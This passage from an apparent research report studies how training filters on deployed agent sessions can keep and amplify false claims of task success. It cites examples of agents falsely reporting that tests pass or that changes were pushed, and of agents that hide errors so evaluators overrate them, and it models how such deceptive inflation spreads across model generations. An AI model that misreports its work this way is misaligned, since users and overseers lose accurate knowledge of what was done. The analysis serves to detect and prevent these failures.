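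Advani overstates the detector's advantage in reporting that it finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge when each flags the same share of runs. False successes made up about 7% of the detector's test data but about 47% of the judge's. Flagging a tenth of the judge's runs could therefore catch at most 21% of the false successes, and the judge caught 13%. The AUROCs, 0.83 for the detector and 0.64 for the judge, are a fairer comparison.

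### Judges that inspect the result

Advani's judges were already old by late 2026 and could only read, while newer ones can also run code, query databases and open files. In Shi, Wang and colleagues' *AJ-Bench* (2026), giving a judge tools and access to the environment raised its F1 score by about 13 points out of 100. F1 combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are correct with the share of positive cases that it finds. The two models tested with tools still reached only 72 and 77.

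*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) evaluates Sauron, a verifier that checks each claim against both the trace and the final state before relying on it. On 2,586 human-labelled requirements from 100 personal-assistant tasks, Sauron reached an F1 of 0.96 at finding unmet requirements, compared with 0.65 for a judge that read only the agent's response.

They also built pairs of runs that were identical except for an inserted fault. Sauron flagged 97% of the faulty runs and 2% of the clean ones. Two other judges given the full trace flagged 84% and 74% of the faulty runs, with more false alarms. Both were weak at detecting silent write failures, in which the agent takes an action but nothing changes, as with the refund that never reached the airline's database. For these failures, both judges flagged the clean runs slightly more often than the faulty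 ones. Sauron separated them perfectly, as did a verifier that only compared the state before and after the run, so access to the state mattered more than access to the trace for this kind of fault.

Judges that inspect the state therefore make a considerable difference, at least when that state still exists. The benchmarks preserve it, but a company selecting old sessions may have only the traces. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that benchmark checks often have access that deployed systems lack, and that a judge is most useful when it reads evidence the agent did not use.

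*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to the company's situation. Its verifier, also called VeriCUA, examines what computer-using agents have done, either on the machine itself or in a recording. On a set of recordings, the verifier agreed with human labels in 87.2% of all cases but only 70.4% of the hard ones. A judge that assessed each recording in a single pass agreed with them in 82.2% of all cases and 57.4% of the hard ones.

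Even a judge with access to evidence can give a verdict that contradicts it. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) found in *Grounded but Not Immune* that one false note about an earlier reviewer's verdict could overturn up to 40% of a tool-using judge's correct verdicts, more often changing them to failure than to success.

### Checks that cover only part of the task

A programmatic check does not use the agent's message, so confident wording does not affect its result. It can still accept a false claim of success if it tests only the part of the task that the agent completed, as when the test run came back clean even though a test had been deleted.

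Sun and colleagues also tested model-written scripts that checked each task's result. The scripts accepted 16.9% of failed runs on Android phones, 25.9% on desktop computers and 21.7% in scientific software. In the scientific software, some scripts looked for the result in the wrong place, and about half of the runs they accepted had failed.

Those scripts rejected most failures in the scientific software, but rarely one that the agent had reported as complete. The agent's words cannot have influenced the scripts. A likely reason is that an agent which wrongly believes it has finished has usually done some of the work, and a shallow check may test only that part. An agent that admits failure has often left more undone. If so, even a filter that ignores everything the agent writes can accept false successes more often than admitted failures.

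*Bounded Loops* (2026) examined 57 published agent loops, programs that keep an agent working until a check passes, and found 47 checks that tested nothing, all in code that had already passed review. It also proves that requiring a judge's approval in addition to a fixed check cannot increase the number of bad runs accepted, because the second requirement can only remove runs. But if the judge removes mostly honest failures, as Advani's judges would tend to, false successes will make up a larger share of the failures that remain.

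A robot experiment shows how badly a shallow check can fail. In *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents wrote programs for robots and saved useful code and notes for later tasks. In one part of the study, the agents practised in simulation without an outside judge, so they had to build their own success checks. One agent, running on Claude Opus 5, wrote a program to check whether an object had been put in the right place. It calibrated the program on 16 attempts. Three of these had failed, and in all three the object had not moved.

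The detector then reported 699 successes, and 91% of them were wrong. The agent stopped trying once the detector reported success, so 637 attempts ended without another grasp. The agent also recorded the detector's verdict in its notes as fact, and all its later sessions started with that note. This run scored 4.6% overall, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two otherwise identical runs without the detector.

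Nothing in the account suggests that the agent was trying to fool anyone. Its three failures were too few and too similar to test the detector well. Even with a random sample of three failures, a detector that accepts 63% of failures would reject all three about 5% of the time. The failures were also too alike to show whether the detector could recognise a near miss, in which the object has moved but to the wrong place. The error passed through saved notes rather than training, so the case does not show that a successor model would learn it. It does show an agent treating its own faulty check as evidence and building on it.

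Checks built by researchers also err when success is hard to observe. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo et al., 2026), a survey of agents that program physical systems, cites a test of 13 detectors that judge from images whether a robot succeeded at its task. The best detector had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, which is the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures.

### From error rates to training data

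To see what these errors do to a training set, let s be the share of sessions that succeed, and let a filter accept a share T of real successes, F of false successes and H of honest failures. The share of false successes in the kept data is then

(1 − s)qF / [sT + (1 − s)(qF + (1 − q)H)].

Suppose a company has 1,000 sessions, of which 600 succeeded, 200 were false successes and 200 were honest failures, so s is 0.6 and q is 0.5. On desktop tasks, the single-pass judge tested by Sun and colleagues accepted 75% of successes and about 28% of failures, while VeriCUA accepted about 71% of successes and 14% of failures. Sun and colleagues do not report separate rates for false successes and honest failures on these tasks, so the table shows two assumed cases, one in which both pass equally often and one in which false successes pass three times as often. Both cases also assume that the agent reports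 all of its real successes.

| Filter | Real successes kept | False successes kept | Honest failures kept | False successes in kept data | q among kept failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 200 | 200 | 20% | 50% |
| Agent's status report | 600 | 200 | 0 | 25% | 100% |
| Single-pass judge, equal pass rates | 450 | 56 | 56 | 10% | 50% |
| Single-pass judge, 3 to 1 | 450 | 84 | 28 | 15% | 75% |
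| VeriCUA, 3 to 1 | 428 | 42 | 14 | 9% | 75% |

By both measures, filtering on the status report is worse than using no filter. The judge removes more than half of the false successes, but if it accepts them at three times the rate of the other kind of failure, it raises q from 50% to 75%. VeriCUA halves the number of false successes again without changing q, because q depends only on how the filter treats the two kinds of failure relative to each other. A developer who measures only a filter's overall accuracy will not see its effect on q.

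The three-to-one ratio is an assumption. Advani's judges and the scripts for scientific software both support its direction, but nobody has measured the ratio for a filter that a company uses on deployed sessions. To measure it, the company would need to sort a sample of failed sessions by what the agent reported and count how many of each kind its filter kept.

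## How false reports pass filters built on user behaviour

Users know what they wanted and can try out the result, so a filter based on their reactions can catch failures that a judge reading the trace would miss. But a reaction is evidence about the work only if the user knows how it turned out, and many users see little more than the agent's closing message.

### What each signal shows

Companies can collect several signals without asking users for a rating.

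| Signal | What it shows | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | The user sent no further message | The user may not have checked, may have fixed the work by hand or may have given up |
| Thanks | The user read the reply and was polite | The user may believe a false report, or may be thanking the agent for trying |
| A new request | The user has moved on | The user may not have found the fault yet |
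| An annoyed follow-up | The user is unhappy with something | The user may have changed their mind or left out a requirement |
| A kept edit | The user has not removed the agent's lines | The lines may be incomplete, or nobody may have read them |
| A merged change | The change got through the project's review | The reviewer may have relied on the agent's summary or on a shallow check |

Only the annoyed follow-up counts against a session. A filter that treats the other signals as approval will accept almost any false report the user believes. The developer in the session with the deleted test could give any of those signals by thanking the agent, asking for something else, keeping all nineteen converted tests or merging the change after a clean test run.

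### Why users stay silent

Some users say nothing because the work is good. Others haven't checked it, have repaired it themselves or have given up on the agent. A company might be able to tell these cases apart from what the user does next, such as rewriting the same file, but the trace often ends with the agent's last message.

To estimate how many failures pass without comment, Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had a language model classify 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It found some kind of failure in 62,557. In 79% of these, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Another 12% were plainly visible, and 9% were mixed. The most common pattern was the "walkaway", in which the user leaves abruptly without explanation. In another, the "confidence trap", the model gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts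 it. A filter that treats silence as acceptance keeps both kinds of conversation, even though the user who walks away may well know that something went wrong.

The 79% partly reflects how short the conversations were. In 63% of them the user sent only one message, so no complaint about the reply could appear. In longer conversations, about half of the failures were invisible. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old prompts. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. But no users saw the new answers, so this comparison can't show how people react to newer models. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often test the result. Developers using coding agents may therefore miss fewer failures than these figures suggest.

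A filter that keeps only conversations without complaints can let through a larger share of failures from users who are fluent with AI, even though they catch more of them. According to *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), 85.6% of failures are invisible among the least fluent users, compared with 22.1% among highly fluent ones. But the highly fluent users' conversations failed much more often, 64% of the time against 24%. Suppose that every successful conversation ends without a complaint. Out of 100 conversations with the least fluent users, the filter would then keep 76 successes and about 21 failures, so failures would make up 21% of what it kept. Out of 100 with highly fluent users, it would keep 36 successes and about 14 failures, or 28%.

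### What complaints reveal

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, a study of sessions from 1,639 code repositories, shows how much a company could learn from complaints alone. A language model read each session and listed episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant. A second pass discarded nearly half of the 29,896 candidates because the conversation did not support them. Two experts examined 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% of the sample genuine.

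Of those 16,118 episodes, 22.58% (about 3,600) involved inaccurate self-reporting. In more than a quarter of these cases, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction, for instance by reporting that it had met a developer's condition when the conversation showed that it had not.

Only 9.33% of all episodes reached a visible resolution. Others may have been resolved too, because developers seldom write back to confirm that something now works. In 91.49% of the visibly resolved episodes, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself unprompted in 2.99%, about 45 episodes. This last figure probably understates how often agents correct themselves, because the study defines misalignment by the developer's correction or pushback and so usually misses mistakes that the agent catches first.

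For the same reason, the study cannot count false claims that nobody noticed. Suppose agents make 1,000 false claims and developers challenge 300 of them. A study of complaints can find at most those 300, and a filter that rejects sessions with complaints removes the same 300 and keeps the other 700. If false reports became more convincing, complaints would fall while the number of false reports in the training data rose. Counting the unnoticed ones requires checking sessions regardless of how the user reacted, as Yang and colleagues did with their random sample of work reports.

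Complaints are also too common for a company to discard every session that contains one. The paper introducing the *SWE-chat* dataset (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) found that users of Claude Code interrupted the agent or pushed back in about half of their prompts. If complaints fell at random, a session with four follow-up messages would have only a 6% chance of containing none. Real complaints probably cluster, so more sessions would survive the filter, but it would still favour short ones, in which the user had little opportunity to find a fault.

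A company could instead look only at the user's last message and the agent's reply to it. That reply is often another claim that the task is done. In one SWE-chat session, the agent reported a successful fix, and the user sent back a screenshot of the feature still failing. If the user had just closed the window, a filter that treats silence as approval would have counted the fix as successful.

Complaints contain useful information. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend planted errors in good answers and asked models to revise them, with or without feedback pointing to the error (*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, 2026). Feedback raised the share of answers fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for a large model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for a small one. They found similar gains with criticism from real conversations, but the automatic grading in that test agreed only weakly with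 human readers.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then asked a judge model to compare the two revisions in cases where only the one made with feedback had fixed the planted error. The judge preferred the large model's corrected answer just 54.6% of the time. A company that uses a judge to decide which complaints to believe could therefore throw away valid ones. They think biased judging explains why earlier work found user feedback unreliable. That work, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025), found that the content of users' feedback improved a model on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

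These results support using complaints to reject or repair a bad session, but not treating the absence of a complaint as approval.

### What users have to go on

Whether a user notices a false report depends partly on how much of the work the report describes. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' closing reports with the logged actions in 5,115 SWE-chat sessions. A typical session contained 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. On average, the reports referred to 9.4% of the actions. A language model given only the report tried to reconstruct which types of action the agent had taken, and scored an average F1 of 0.20.

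A useful report has to leave out most of the log, so a low percentage is not a sign of dishonesty. The measure also matches each claim to at most one action, so if an agent truthfully writes that it updated twelve files, only one of the edits counts as mentioned. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) uses a different test, which compares how well questions about the state of the task can be answered from the report and from the execution record.

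Some false reports claim a result when the agent never took the action that would have established it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe a session that ended with "All tests pass", although the agent had only searched the text of the test files and never run them. Another agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the remote repository, but the log contained no push. A user deciding whether to believe either report would have to open the log to see that the action was missing.

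When an agent's actions departed from its original plan, its report also tended to resemble the plan instead of the log, and this tendency grew the further the actions departed. Such a report may convince a user who remembers the plan, because it describes what the agent said it would do. The comparison uses only broad types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands, so it does not establish that the reports were false.

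Checking agents' claims is difficult even with the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to judge whether logged actions supported the claims, and compared its verdicts on 99 claims with a human reader's. The human found 63 claims unsupported, but the model judged 37 of those supported. The researchers therefore draw no conclusions from the model's estimate of how many claims were false.

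### Kept and merged code

A company can look at whether users keep the agent's work instead of interpreting what they write. In the September 2026 release of SWE-chat, 59.4% of agent-written lines were kept in the users' commits, the saved versions of their projects. The figure was 44.3% in the April release, which covered far fewer repositories. Users chose not to commit most of the lost lines.

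Deleting code is fairly good evidence that the user did not want it. Baumann and colleagues examined 100 deletions of agent-written code and found that 92 did not reappear in the commit in any form. Keeping code is weaker evidence that it works. Agent-written code survived more often in "vibe coding" sessions (65.0%), where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, than in sessions where the user and the agent wrote it together (55.9%). The agents may have done better work in the vibe coding sessions, or the users may have checked it less closely.

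The security results make the second explanation more plausible. A vulnerability scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 committed lines in vibe coding and 0.15 in joint work. The two kinds of session differ in their users and projects, so lack of scrutiny may not be the only cause. A filter that selects sessions for high survival would still keep more of the code with the higher rate of vulnerabilities.

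Survival also doesn't account for work the agent never did. In the example of the deleted test, every line of the nineteen converted tests could survive, giving a perfect score. Requiring that the change be merged may add a review by another person, but a reviewer who reads the same summary and sees the same clean test run can also overlook the missing test.

### Training on thanks

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested what happens when a model learns from its users' reactions every night. Small language models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters attempted 30 tasks a day for a simulated user. A separate model read the user's reactions and chose which attempts to use for that night's fine-tuning. Kongsilp ran 127 of these simulations, each covering between 14 days and a year, and some used other ways to choose the attempts.

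In the shopping tasks, the simulated user knew whether each purchase was right. The first version of the reaction reader still classified "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise with confidence above 0.9. A second version, trained on a wider range of reactions, also classified polite users who were giving up as satisfied. Three of its five simulations collapsed after the model trained on such attempts on the first night. The third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five models performed close to the level of models trained on true outcomes. They then declined slowly, although the accepted attempts remained mostly correct. Kongsilp attributes the decline to too few examples.

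A better reader could not solve the problem in tau2-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Advani also used. Customers there see the conversation but not the database, so they could not know that the agent had failed. The reader interpreted their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it selected were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. The exact percentage probably depends a good deal on how often such small models fail. A stronger agent would fail less often, so customers would thank it for fewer failures.

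Across the 97 two-week shopping simulations, models did their tasks worse when failed attempts made up more of their training data (rank correlation −0.81). Kongsilp did not measure whether the models also reported more of their failures as successes, and a polite user may also thank an agent that admits it failed.

The effect on q depends on which failures users complain about. An honest report of failure can prompt a reply. If the agent says that it could not convert the twentieth test, the developer may tell it to try again, and a filter could classify that as a complaint. A false report of success gives no such prompt. In the earlier example of 200 false successes and 200 honest failures, if users complain after 80 of the false successes and 160 of the honest failures, a silence filter keeps 120 false successes and 40 honest failures, so q rises from 50% to 75%.

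The difference could also be smaller, or even reversed. Some users who learn that the agent has failed will leave without complaining, so those honest reports of failure also pass the filter.

### Rewarding what the evaluator believes

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses mathematically what happens when the people who evaluate an agent see only part of its work. It studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a developer learns a reward function from people's choices between runs and then trains the agent to maximise it. The results also apply to direct preference optimisation.

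Let G(s) be the true return of a run s, meaning the total value of what happened. The evaluator sees only an observation o(s), such as a log, and forms a belief B(s′ | o) about which run s′ produced it. The believed return is the average value of the possible runs, weighted by that belief:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) · G(s′).

The evaluator tends to choose the run with the higher believed return, and does so more reliably when the difference is large. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if they reflected the true return. If each run always produces the same observation and there is enough data, RLHF trains the agent to maximise the believed return instead.

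The evaluator can be wrong in two directions. The overestimation error is the amount by which the believed return exceeds the true one, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error is the reverse. Lang and colleagues use them to define two faults, each relative to a reference policy:

- Deceptive inflation: the agent has a higher average overestimation error and a higher average believed return.
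- Overjustification: the agent has a lower average underestimation error but a lower average true return. It gives the evaluator a more accurate picture at too great a cost to the work.

They prove that if the policy RLHF favours, the one with the highest believed return, does not also have the highest true return, it must show at least one of these faults relative to the policy that does. Average believed return equals average true return plus overestimation minus underestimation, so a policy with a lower true return can have the highest believed return only if it has more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

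#### An agent that hides installation errors

In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a package for running computations on a graphics card. Installing the drivers earns 1 point. A successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress the installation's error messages. If it does, a success still appears in the log, but a failure leaves no message, so the log looks as if the agent had stopped after installing the drivers. A hidden failure subtracts a further r points because the evaluator dislikes concealment.

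When the log mentions only the drivers, the evaluator believes with probability p that the agent hid a failure, and otherwise that it never tried. The believed return is then 1 − p(5 + r). An openly logged failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding the failure therefore looks better whenever

p < 5 / (5 + r).

Suppose that r is 5, which puts the threshold at 50%, and that the CUDA installation works half the time.

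| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True return | Believed return, p = 20% | Believed return, p = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −1 | −5 |
| Installs CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA with errors hidden | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Normal logging is the best choice, but an evaluator who suspects a hidden failure only 20% of the time rewards the agent for hiding errors, and the agent learns deceptive inflation. At 60%, the evaluator favours normal logging.

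More suspicion does not always help. If the installation works only 20% of the time, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, for a true return of 1. But at p = 60%, the evaluator values an openly logged attempt at −1 and stopping at −5, because stopping looks like a hidden failure. RLHF then teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it has nothing to hide, which is called overjustification.

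Another example is closer to a filter that treats silence as success. The agent's task is to install Python and then NumPy, a numerical library. The NumPy installer prints a message only if it fails, so an evaluator who sees no message may assume the installation succeeded. If the evaluator is confident enough of that, the agent gets the highest believed return by never installing NumPy, because this avoids any risk of a visible failure.

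#### Assumptions and possible corrections

In these examples, the evaluator considers only explanations that fit the log and doesn't know the agent's actual policy. An evaluator who knew exactly how often the agent hid failures, and reasoned perfectly from that, would estimate its return correctly on average, so the incentive to deceive would disappear. Real users know much less about the agent and may be slow to adjust their suspicion when its behaviour changes.

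A developer could instead correct for the evaluator's limited view when learning the reward. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small test cases where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong action. The correction produced the best action in three, though they attribute one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, the agent still hid its errors. The method could not determine from the evaluator's choices how much a successful installation with errors suppressed was worth compared with an ordinary one, because both left the same log. The method also requires the developer to know what evaluators believe when they see a given log, which varies from person to person.

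The theorem describes an agent that training has fully optimised for believed return. A single round of fine-tuning on accepted sessions may not optimise the agent that far, so the theory shows which direction training pushes it but not how much a successor would change. Lang and colleagues also assume that what the evaluator sees depends only on the state of the environment, which leaves out the agent's account of its work. In a deployed session, the closing message is often most of what the user sees. An agent could then raise its believed return by writing that the installation had succeeded, without suppressing any errors.

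## What selection does to the rate of false claims

A simple model with three kinds of run estimates how much selection could change a successor's reports. The results are calculated from the model's assumptions, so they are only as good as those assumptions.

### The odds of a false report

Every run in the model is a true success, a false success or an honest failure. The acceptance filter keeps them with probabilities a_S, a_F and a_H, which an earlier formula wrote as T, F and H. Among the failures that the filter keeps, the share of false successes is

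q′ = q·a_F / [q·a_F + (1 − q)·a_H].

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, q/(1 − q), the number of false reports for each honest one:

q′/(1 − q′) = (a_F / a_H) · q/(1 − q).

This describes the training data. The model also assumes that, after its own failures, the successor claims success or admits failure in the same proportions as in the failed runs in the data. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, shows that this follows if the successor imitates the accepted runs exactly. Training then multiplies the probability of each action in a given situation by the acceptance rate after that action, divided by the average acceptance rate in that situation. At the end of a failed run, where the agent can either claim success or admit failure, this rule gives the formula above. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) analyses a version of the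 rule that goes back to at least 1997.

The odds formula does not include a_S, the acceptance rate for true successes. Amplification requires a_F to be greater than a_H, which can be the case even when a filter keeps mostly true successes. For example, a filter might keep 90% of true successes, 10% of false successes and 1% of honest failures. If 60% of runs succeed and q is 50%, true successes make up 96% of the data this filter keeps, but the filter still multiplies the odds of a false report by ten and raises q to 91%.

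If the two rates are close, selection changes little. In Russo's example, a model chooses equally often between two actions, one that succeeds 49.5% of the time and one that succeeds 50.5% of the time. After one round of imitating the successes, it chooses the better action 50.5% of the time.

### A worked example

Suppose 60% of runs are true successes, 20% are false successes and 20% are honest failures. Let a_S be 0.9, a_F be 0.6 and a_H be 0.1. Tests of judges and shallow checks support putting a_F above a_H, but the values are assumptions. For the table, suppose also that each successor succeeds at the same rate as the original agent.

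| | True successes | False successes | Honest failures | Claim precision | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent, 1,000 runs | 600 (60%) | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) | 75% | 50% |
| The 680 runs kept | 540 (79.4%) | 120 (17.6%) | 20 (2.9%) | 81.8% | 85.7% |
| Successor, 1,000 runs | 600 (60%) | 343 (34.3%) | 57 (5.7%) | 63.6% | 85.7% |
| Its successor, 1,000 runs | 600 (60%) | 389 (38.9%) | 11 (1.1%) | 60.7% | 97.3% |

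The successor makes many more false claims than the original agent, and its claim precision falls from 75% to 63.6%. Yet an engineer who audits the kept data will find them cleaner than the original runs, with false successes down from 20% to 17.6% and claim precision up from 75% to 81.8%.

The data look cleaner because the filter discards most of the failures, of both kinds. Discarding these records does not make the agent better at the task, so the successor still fails 400 times in 1,000. When it fails, the most relevant examples it has learned from are the 140 failures left in the data, 120 of which end in a claim of success. To notice the problem, the engineer would have to compare the false successes with the honest failures instead of with the whole dataset.

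The filter would also accept more of the successor's runs, 75% compared with 68% for the original agent, although the share of true successes is no higher. Russo proves that exactly imitating selected runs can never lower the rate at which runs meet the selection criterion. Here the criterion is acceptance, so a company that tracks its acceptance rate would see each model do better than the last.

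### When the successor also does better work

Assuming that ability stays the same is pessimistic, because most of the kept traces show competent work. If training raises the successor's success rate from 60% to 80%, its false successes fall to 17.1% of all runs and its claim precision rises to 82.4%, even though q is still 85.7%. The successor produces fewer false successes in total than the original agent if its success rate is above about 77%.

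A more optimistic assumption comes from research on image generators. Midjourney, for example, shows the user four images and lets them enlarge a favourite, and a public dataset collects these favourites. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse what happens if each new model trains on the images that users picked from the previous one. A user who sees K images picks image x with a probability proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) is a reward that measures how much people like it. When K is very large, the new model produces x with probability

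pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · e^r(x) / (average of e^r under pₜ).

Replacing e^r(x) with the acceptance rate gives the three-class model again, except that selection now changes how often the model succeeds as well as how it reports. The successor would match the proportions in the kept data exactly, with 79.4% true successes, 17.6% false successes and 2.9% honest failures. It would report 85.7% of its failures as successes, the same q as before.

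Ferbach and colleagues prove that repeated selection concentrates the model on the highest-reward outputs among those the first model could produce. They tested this on small images in ten classes. When the reward was a classifier's estimated probability that an image showed an aeroplane, aeroplanes displaced the other classes over ten rounds. When they instead rewarded images that the classifier could identify confidently, whatever the class, the class proportions still became increasingly uneven because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A filter that favours tidy-looking sessions could likewise increase false reports without anyone intending it.

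If the filter accepts true successes most often, repeated selection should eventually favour them. But an agent can't simply produce more true successes in the way an image generator can produce more aeroplanes. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves that, for a broad class of multi-step problems, repeated selection converges to the best result possible using actions that the first model had some chance of taking. That result is a true success if the agent sometimes completes the task, but if it can never complete the task, the filter accepts false successes most often, so q rises towards 100%.

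Selection can increase false claims for some time even when a task is possible. The next table uses the same acceptance rates for a hard task that the agent completes in 5% of its attempts. The agent's failures are split evenly between false successes and honest failures. The table assumes that each successor produces these three outcomes in the same proportions as the kept data.

| Rounds of selection | True successes | False successes | Honest failures |
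|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 1 | 12% | 75% | 13% |
| 2 | 19% | 79% | 2% |
| 4 | 35% | 65% | Under 0.1% |
| 6 | 55% | 45% | Under 0.1% |

Each round multiplies the ratio of false successes to honest failures by 6, but the ratio of true successes to false ones by only 1.5. Honest reports of failure therefore become rare long before the agent becomes reliable. After two rounds, the agent would falsely claim success in 79% of its attempts at this task.

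*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reaches a less optimistic conclusion about the long run. It analyses a simple statistical model that is repeatedly retrained on its own outputs, after a verifier removes those it judges wrong. The model's estimates can improve at first, but they eventually settle on the values the verifier treats as correct, even if those are wrong. A stricter verifier changes how fast the estimates settle, but not their final values.

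### Filters that keep no honest failures

If the filter relies on the agent's own status report, a_H is zero, so q reaches 100% in one round, however low it was before. Under exact imitation, later rounds cannot undo this, because selection cannot bring back behaviour that the model no longer shows. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) describes the same limit in reinforcement learning. Actual language models rarely give a response a probability of exactly zero, so some honest reports would probably survive.

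Selection cannot noticeably raise q for agents that already report completion in almost every failed run. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents with out-of-date experience reported completion at the end of 347 of 348 failed runs, even though they had complete documentation.

A perfect filter keeps every true success and no failures. The odds formula then gives zero divided by zero, because the data contain no examples of how to report a failure. Every trace ends in a true claim of success, so the goal misgeneralisation described earlier can occur. How the successor reports failure depends on how it generalises from successful runs.

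*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on how models generalise to cases they can't handle. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with answers from A to D. They labelled half of the questions outside the model's knowledge B and the other half C, regardless of the correct answer. On new unfamiliar questions, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C, while on familiar questions it still favoured the correct answers. In a similar test with trivia questions, they labelled the unfamiliar examples "I don't know", and the model gave that answer more often as the test questions became less familiar. When they gave the same number of "I don't know" labels to random questions instead, the model gave that answer about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar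 questions.

This supports the main assumption of the three-class model, that a successor reports its failures the way failures are reported in its training data. It also suggests that a perfect filter could raise q. The hardest tasks in the filtered data all end in "done", so the successor might default to "done" on even harder tasks. This is a conjecture, because Kang and colleagues tested factual questions, but an agent often has direct evidence of its failure, such as an error message, and may learn to take it into account.

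In related work, *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal reports that training only on correctly labelled outcomes can still make a model more likely to exploit flaws in how its work is scored. In that experiment, 32% of the reasoning traces contained a stated intention to pass the tests. A filter that checks only the outcome doesn't remove this reasoning.

### Adding checked reports of failure

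A developer can dilute the effect by adding failed runs whose reports someone has checked. Suppose that only 10% of these reports falsely claim success, and that the added runs carry a share w of the training weight on failures. The successor's rate is then

(1 − w)·q′ + w·0.1.

With w at one half and the acceptance rates from the worked example, q falls from 50% to 48% and settles at about 47%. That is much lower than 97% after two rounds, but still far above the 10% in the added data, because each round of selection raises q again. The table shows where q settles for different values of w.

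| Share of failure weight on checked reports | Rate at which q settles |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 25% | 73% |
| 50% | 47% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 14% |

These shares apply only to the failures, so the number of extra runs can be fairly small. The kept data in the example contain 140 failures. Adding 140 checked failures would give the 50% row, and they would make up about 17% of the enlarged dataset. Adding any number of true successes would not help, because they contain no examples of how to report a failure.

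Ferbach and colleagues find a similar compromise for image generators. When they mix selected images with reference images, such as real photographs, the average reward still ends up higher than in the reference images alone. But the model is guaranteed to stay within a fixed distance of the reference images if the selected share of the data is small enough. When users choose between two images, that share must be less than half. In their experiment, where one-third of the images were selected, the ten image classes kept roughly equal shares.

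Dilution also makes the result less sensitive to small differences in the filter. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) extends the theory to users whose tastes differ. It proves that without reference data, a limited change in the reward can greatly change where repeated training ends up. Enough reference data removes this instability. For example, if a_F is 10% higher than a_H, selection alone slowly pushes q towards 100%, and if it is 10% lower, towards zero. With half of the failure weight on the checked reports, q settles at 11% in the first case and 9% in the second.

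A small amount of reference data may not help much. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not protect an image generator from people who deliberately picked bad outputs.

### How well the assumptions hold

Real imitation is less exact than the model assumes. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave language models traits such as superstitious optimism, then trained each new model on its predecessor's outputs without selecting among them. The odds formula predicts no change here, because every output is equally likely to enter the data. In supervised fine-tuning, the traits mostly persisted or faded. When the training data were free-form documents, the traits grew substantially in only 12 of 270 trials. Training can therefore lose some of a habit, and the successor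 in the worked example might not reach 85.7%. If it moved only halfway there from 50%, its q would be 68%.

By contrast, when Roe and colleagues kept training the same model with direct preference optimisation, using its latest outputs as the preferred responses, its traits reliably grew. The growth mostly disappeared when they started each round from the original model. The traits concerned tone and outlook, so false claims might behave differently, but the results suggest that continually updating one model is riskier than training each successor from the original.

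The length of the closing message may also matter. If an agent writes 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in a session and 200 of them are the closing message, that message provides about 1% of the training signal in imitation, depending on how predictable it is. This makes no difference if imitation is exact, because the successor then matches every part of the trace, but a short training run may change the reports less than the work. However, closing messages resemble one another more than most other parts of a trace do, so the model may need fewer examples to learn them.

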